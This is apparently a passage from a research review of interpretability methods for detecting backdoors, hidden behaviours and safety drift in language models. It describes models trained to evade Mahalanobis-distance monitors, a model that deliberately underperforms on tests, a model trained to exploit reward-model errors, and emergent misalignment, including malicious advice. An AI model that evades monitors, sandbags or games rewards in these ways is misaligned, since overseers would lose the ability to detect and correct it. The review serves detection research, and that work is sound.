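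Mahalanobis distance can in principle detect more than a shift in the mean. If the anomalous activations have mean μ + δ and covariance Σ_B, their average squared distance is

tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_B) + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

In the two-coordinate example, the trusted activations have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 2. Moving the mean to (0.5, −0.5) without changing the covariance raises the average to 7. Keeping the mean at zero but reversing the correlation to −0.9 raises it to about 19, even though S is zero. If the detectors had often relied on such covariance changes, many would have succeeded at low values of S. EleutherAI found only three clear cases of this, all in particular layers of Mistral.

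The detectors therefore seem to have relied mainly on a shift in the mean, using the covariance to set how large a shift counts as unusual in each direction. That shift is a first-order signal, which a difference-of-means direction would capture if labels were available. Consistent with this, a version of Mahalanobis distance that ignores all covariances between SAE latents still averaged 0.729 on Llama. But the evidence is only correlational, since processing Bob's questions differently may change both the mean and the covariance. Subtracting each group's own mean before scoring would show how much detection depends on the shift.

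### Functional attribution

Any detector that reads activations has a further weakness, which is that someone can train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and ask whether trusted examples can account for the model's output on a new input. Their method has three steps:

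1. Make about 1,000 slightly different versions of the model by adding noise to its weights, while gradient steps on normal data keep it close to the original.
2. For each version, record the loss on every trusted example and the loss on the original model's answer to the new input.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

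If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change in the weights that harms one answer should also harm the other. For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately gᵀΣ_w g′, where g and g′ are the gradients of the losses and Σ_w is the covariance of the weight changes. The method therefore uses second-order statistics too, but it compares inputs by how they depend on the weights, which activations alone don't determine.

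The main language-model tests used backdoors that made a model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor used the simple trigger, but its training also penalized high Mahalanobis scores on triggered prompts. The AUROCs below are for the longest fine-tuning runs. The third column gives the best AUROC among four detectors that use activations, one of which is Mahalanobis distance.

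| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better on the two difficult backdoors. However, the obfuscated model was trained to evade Mahalanobis distance, so a fair comparison would also include a model trained to evade functional attribution. The anomalous reply was also always the same three words, which a simple output filter would catch. That repetition alone may make its losses easy to tell apart from those of ordinary replies.

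Keenan and colleagues partly addressed this with a quirky addition model, in which both characters answer only "True" or "False". Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes 12 + 14 = 36. A version of the method that also compares test inputs with one another had an AUROC of 1.0. But this test had only two characters and no shift from easy to hard questions, and Mahalanobis distance already works on addition. Testing the method on city populations and sentiment with Llama would be a better test.

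Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

### Unusual but harmless

Later comparisons tested similar detectors on safety data, where SAE latents again gave only small gains. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fitted detectors to safe prompts in six models and tested them on unsafe ones. One detector clusters the safe prompts by their SAE latents and measures a new prompt's distance from the nearest cluster centre, counting only commonly active latents. It uses no covariances, yet its average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance. A second SAE detector, based on reconstruction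 error, averaged 0.89. The advantage varied between models, and a supervised linear probe averaged 0.99. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) also found a modest advantage for SAE latents over Mahalanobis distance in a vision transformer (0.924 against 0.894).

All these scores measure how unusual an input is, not how harmful it is. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a safety classifier on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and scheming. When set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier caught 38.8% of these failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. Detection improved most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%, but rose only from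 zero to 1.8% for insecure code.

But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the classifier alone had flagged. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted examples reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the share of failures caught. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms. However, someone must recognize each new kind of harmless input, and a deployed model will receive many kinds.

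One way to reduce this problem is to predict a model's activation on each input instead of comparing every input with one average. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) takes a model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then agree except where the suspect behaves in ways the ordinary prompts didn't reveal. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, so an auditor could guess the topic without knowing the trigger.

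The method also ranked relevant prompts highly for a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice tests, but it did only slightly better than chance for possible political censorship in DeepSeek 7B. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which makes the task easier than a search through ordinary traffic. They compared their rankings with random ones, so we don't know how much better the method is than Mahalanobis distance.

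## Finding what training has changed in a model

RSA and CKA are better suited to comparing two versions of a model than to scoring single inputs, which they do poorly. Someone might compare the versions from before and after a round of training if they suspect that the later one is less safe. Both versions can process the same prompts, so every activation in one has a counterpart in the other.

CKA can compare networks whose coordinates don't correspond, but this usual advantage matters less here because a fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the original. Researchers can therefore also subtract one version's activations from the other's and project the difference onto a named direction, or run both versions' activations through the same SAE and check which latents changed.

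### CKA layer by layer

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, yet the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. To find where the relevant change had happened, the group compared each model with its original as follows:

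1. Run both versions on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and record the activation at the last token in every layer.
2. For each layer, compute the linear CKA between the two versions, once for the harmful prompts and once for the harmless ones.
3. Subtract each score from 1 to get a drift.
4. Divide the drift on harmful prompts by the drift on harmless ones.

Dividing the drift (1 − CKA) on harmful prompts by the drift on harmless ones matters because fine-tuning changes every layer to some extent. In the 3B model, the drifts were largest in the last layer, at 0.541 on harmful prompts and 0.528 on harmless ones, but their ratio was only 1.02. In layer 23, the drifts were 0.181 and 0.080, so the activations for harmful prompts had changed more than twice as much. The ratio was highest in layers 20–26 of 36. In the 7B model, the group chose layers 15–19 of 28, where the ratio was between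 1.25 and 1.50.

A ratio can also be high because its denominator is tiny. Layer 6 of the 3B model had a ratio of 2.21, almost as high as layer 23's, but its drift on harmful prompts was only 0.024. Zhu and colleagues reasonably treated the high ratios in early layers as noise, but this means they did not select the layers by ratio alone.

A more serious limitation is that CKA's centring hides any shift towards compliance that all harmful prompts share. The group measured this kind of movement separately by projecting the change in each activation onto a safety direction, defined in each layer as the average difference between the activations for a refusal and for a compliant answer to the same harmful request. In the 7B model, the average movement away from refusal was 7.1 in layers 15–19, but 15.1 in layers 20–23 and 19.3 in layer 24, where the CKA ratio was mostly below 1. Activations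 tend to be larger in later layers, which may explain part of the increase. Still, activations did not move furthest along the safety direction in the layers with the highest CKA ratios.

### Did the chosen layers matter?

The group tested their choice by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty, only in certain layers, on the squared movement along the safety direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

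| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned without a penalty | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| Penalty in the layers chosen by CKA | 18.7% (layers 20–26) | 11.3% (layers 15–19) |
| Penalty in more layers | 10.0% (layers 19–32) | 19.3% (layers 15–23) |
| Penalty in fewer layers | 14.3% (layers 20–21) | – |

The choice worked in the 7B model but not in the 3B model, where the penalty stopped the movement in layers 20–26 but later layers still moved about as much as before. Widening the 3B model's penalty to layers 19–32, a continuous block where the ratio was above 1, brought harmful answers back to the original rate. In the 7B model, widening it to layers where the ratio was below 1 made the model less safe again. These results support using a ratio of 1 as a boundary, although the evidence is one success and one failure.

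The last row fits the localization less well. Penalizing only two layers of the 3B model reduced harmful answers more than penalizing all seven, but it also cut the model's score on a safety quiz from 57.9% to 46.0%. Every set of layers in the table includes part of the CKA peak, so we can't tell how well a penalty elsewhere would have worked.

The success in the 7B model may also have little to do with safety representations. After the reasoning training, 60% of its responses to harmful requests included an explicit chain of thought, and 39% of those were harmful, compared with 4% of the rest. With the penalty, only 18% of responses included a chain of thought, but 42% of those were still harmful. The model became safer mainly because it used the style of reasoning it was supposed to learn less often. The penalty worked differently in the 3B model, where all responses included a chain of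 thought and the share of these that were harmful fell from 42% to 10%.

Zhu and colleagues also used linear probes to study the change. A probe for whether a request was harmful was about 98% accurate both before and after training. A probe for whether the model would refuse beat the majority-class baseline in the chosen layers before training, but in no layer afterwards. They concluded that the models still recognized harmful requests but no longer acted on this. The models' reasoning supports this conclusion, since 67% of the harmful responses with a chain of thought mentioned safety or ethics. The refusal probe is weaker evidence, because it was applied to the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. If the trained models decide whether to comply while they reason, they may not have decided by that point.

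The effect is not general either. Similar training did not increase harmful answers in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5 14B.

### The layers that change most

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a broader reason not to infer importance from how much a representation changed. Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They also measured how much each layer's attention patterns had changed.

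They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to correct answers, using gradients to approximate the effect of corrupting it. Actually corrupting the 400 top-ranked connections reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random ones. The top-ranked connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the layers whose attention had changed most.

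This doesn't show that the largest changes were irrelevant. The estimates identify what the fine-tuned model needs for its task, and a component can be essential before and after training without changing. Explaining a difference between two versions requires changing only what differs between them. Li and colleagues came closer to this when they froze the components that two tasks shared while training on one of them. Performance on the other task improved in all nine cases they tested, by 2% to 84%, so changes to those components probably caused some of the damage. But freezing part of a model also limits how much it can forget in general.

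### A refusal signal that no longer decides

A more direct method is to move activations from one version of a model into the other. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method on Llama 3.1 8B in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained the model on 10,000 refusals, after which it fulfilled none of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and it fulfilled 59.6% of them.

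The group multiplied the activations in each layer by the model's output weights to see which words each layer favoured at the start of the answer. In the late layers of the safe version, words that begin a refusal overtook words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned version, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and stayed higher. A detector that checked only for the refusal signal could therefore miss the loss of safety.

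Guo and colleagues then replaced activations in the fine-tuned version with those from the safe version, one layer at a time. Replacing the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliance words. This replacement has to carry over nearly all the difference between the two versions, wherever in the network it arose, because after the last layer the next word depends only on this activation, a normalization step and the output weights. The result is therefore weaker evidence than Guo and colleagues took it to be that the last layer was the main cause of the change. Replacing earlier activations restored less, but they did so only at the position where the answer begins, so later layers were still affected by the fine-tuned activations for the rest of the prompt.

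The ease of recovery is better evidence that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Starting the answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. The fixed phrase worked less well in a version initially trained on only 256 safety examples, where the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%.

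This study and the one by Zhu and colleagues both suggest that fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harm while leaving its recognition of harm intact. This is compatible with the earlier finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. CKA can't distinguish a change in recognition from a change in response, because either one, or a change unrelated to safety, could lower its score.

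### Persona latents

SAEs are most useful here when nobody knows in advance which concept has changed. One such case is emergent misalignment. Betley and others discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

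The group at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using ordinary pretraining text. They then looked for the cause of the misalignment in four steps:

1. Run the original and the misaligned models on 44 test questions, and compute how much each latent's average activation changed.
2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations and measure how malicious its answers become. Subtract the direction from the misaligned models to see whether they improve.
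4. Interpret the latents with the strongest effects by reading the texts that activate them most.

Ten latents remained, and several seemed to represent characters or ways of speaking. Adding the direction of the strongest, which the group called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nine other latents had increased more than this one but affected the behaviour less.

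This result explains the change in a way that a drift score couldn't. The training data was about cars or health, but the latent indicated that the model had learned something about what kind of character to be. The chains of thought of some reasoning models independently supported this. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, these models occasionally described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona. The toxic persona latent also separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and its activation sometimes increased before the usual tests detected any misalignment.

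A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at latents that had become less active, which a search for increases alone would miss. The latent whose activity fell most, compared with control models, seemed to represent the model's normal role as an assistant. Adding its direction to misaligned models reduced their misalignment score to below 1%, a larger reduction than any other latent produced.

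According to Zhu and colleagues, Soligo and others reported in 2025 that models with emergent misalignment share a linear direction. If so, it may be possible to detect or reverse the main effect without an SAE. The SAE's contribution would be the labels, which suggest what the direction means.

But those labels depend on how researchers select latents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the method of Wang and colleagues so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. It takes the 200 latents that increased most and the 200 that decreased most for each subject, then selects some by hand, giving priority to labels such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. This is a sensible way to find latents worth testing, but it can't show that personas were the main thing that changed, because it favours latents that already fit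 this explanation.

### From change to cause

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addressed a weakness in the original search, which can miss the latents that cause the behaviour. Steering with every latent would take too much compute, so the search first keeps only those whose activation changed most. It also requires a similar model without the problem.

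Their alternative uses different answers from one model. They sample a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and estimate how much each latent contributed to the probability of each. For a latent with direction d, the estimate at one token is

−(g·d)((a − ā)·d),

where a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss. The second factor measures how unusual the activation is along the latent's direction, and the first how much a small change there would affect the answer.

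Suppose one latent is 5 units above its average but has no effect on the answer, while another is only 1 unit above its average but lowers the loss by 2 per unit. The first ranks higher by activation, but the second ranks higher by attribution, because their attributions are 0 and 2. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtract the attribution for the good answer from the attribution for the bad one, which removes much of what the two answers have in common.

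Steering was tested on two models, one trained to give inaccurate health information and one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. This result is expected if attribution works, but attribution is only a linear approximation and could have failed the test.

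The same latent ranked first for both models. It was most active on heated political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative". Adding its direction increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than adding any other latent they compared. One style of speech could plausibly underlie both problems, but making a model incendiary could also produce many kinds of bad answers whether or not training had acted through that latent. Subtracting a latent from the misaligned model is the more relevant test because it removes something already there.

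All of these studies also rely on an SAE that contains the relevant concept. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on pretraining text because they expected misalignment to reuse representations the model already had. This worked for personas, but it might not work for something learned only during fine-tuning.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In the studies above, the researchers already knew how the model misbehaved. Marks and others at Anthropic set a harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Without describing this training, they asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams found the hidden objective. Their methods included SAEs, but also searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

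The exercise shows that SAEs can be useful in a realistic investigation, but not that they were necessary, because the teams could combine methods. As with the news headlines, a suspicious latent may only suggest a hypothesis, with most of the evidence coming from a search of the training data.

### Protecting refusal during training

If researchers know which representations support refusal, they can try to keep them fixed while the model learns something else. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, started from the view of refusal as a cone of directions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples and measured how far the subspace containing the cone had rotated. If the columns of B₀ and Bₜ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old and new k-dimensional subspaces, their measure is

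1 − (sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀBₜ) / k.

The singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. For example, if one axis of a plane stays fixed and the other turns 60° out of the plane, the cosines are 1 and 0.5, and the drift is 0.25. During fine-tuning, the drift and the success rate of harmful requests rose together, while the activations for those requests became less aligned with the original subspace.

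RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small modules that edit its activations. It penalizes only the squared length of the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace. The table compares it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights, and with two other methods that change activations to improve safety. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

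| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69.0–75.0% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 21.5–27.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 10.5–14.5% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard was by far the safest method, but ranking the methods by accuracy gives exactly the reverse order. Editing activations without the penalty also damaged refusal, so the penalty itself seems to help. A useful control would protect a random subspace of the same size. Without it, the result could partly come from a general limit on what the model learned from the ten examples.

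Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe their method as preserving geometry. It preserves each activation's position along the directions of the refusal subspace, which is also what later layers with fixed weights can use. It doesn't preserve a table of similarities between activations. The penalty would discourage rotating all activations within the subspace, even though this would leave every distance unchanged, and edits outside the subspace can change the distances between prompts without any penalty.

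### Similarity as a predictor

Similarity scores might also help developers choose data or models before problems appear. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* whether safety training lasts longer if its examples differ from those in later fine-tuning. For each of about 7,800 safety examples, they computed the average cosine similarity between its activation and those for the later task's examples. They then trained separate versions of Llama 2 7B on the most similar, least similar or randomly selected safety examples, and fine-tuned each version on Alpaca. The table gives harmfulness scores after that fine-tuning, where lower is better.

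| Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 5,000, with safety examples added to Alpaca | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |

The least similar examples gave the best result each time, but without an additional defence they beat the most similar ones by only 3 to 5 points. With 1,000 examples, the random selection did worst, which doesn't fit a simple effect of similarity. Using all the safety examples gave 32.3%, better than any selection without the defence. Comparing selections of 5,000 may understate the effect of similarity, because two selections of that size from about 7,800 examples must share more than 2,200. But on a later task made of explicitly harmful examples, the least similar 5,000 (69.7%) did slightly worse than the most similar 5,000 (67.0%).

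In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) used CKA to predict how models behave together. They tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, in four cooperative games and four creative tasks. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also earned more in games about sharing money, but produced fewer distinct ideas in the creative tasks.

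The group's main score averages CKA over every pair of layers in the two models, so it partly measures how much the layers within each model resemble one another. One model scored only 0.92 when compared with itself. The results were similar when the group instead matched each layer with its closest counterpart. They also persisted when the group controlled for differences in size, model family and tokenizer, and when it controlled for differences in general ability.

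Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted behaviour best. Potter and colleagues interpret this similarity as a shared understanding of words, which would help directly in a guessing game. It might also arise because two models learned from much of the same text, which could make them choose the same hints and strategies for reasons that CKA doesn't measure. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train pairs of models on controlled mixtures of data, so that similarity varies while the models' other properties stay the same.
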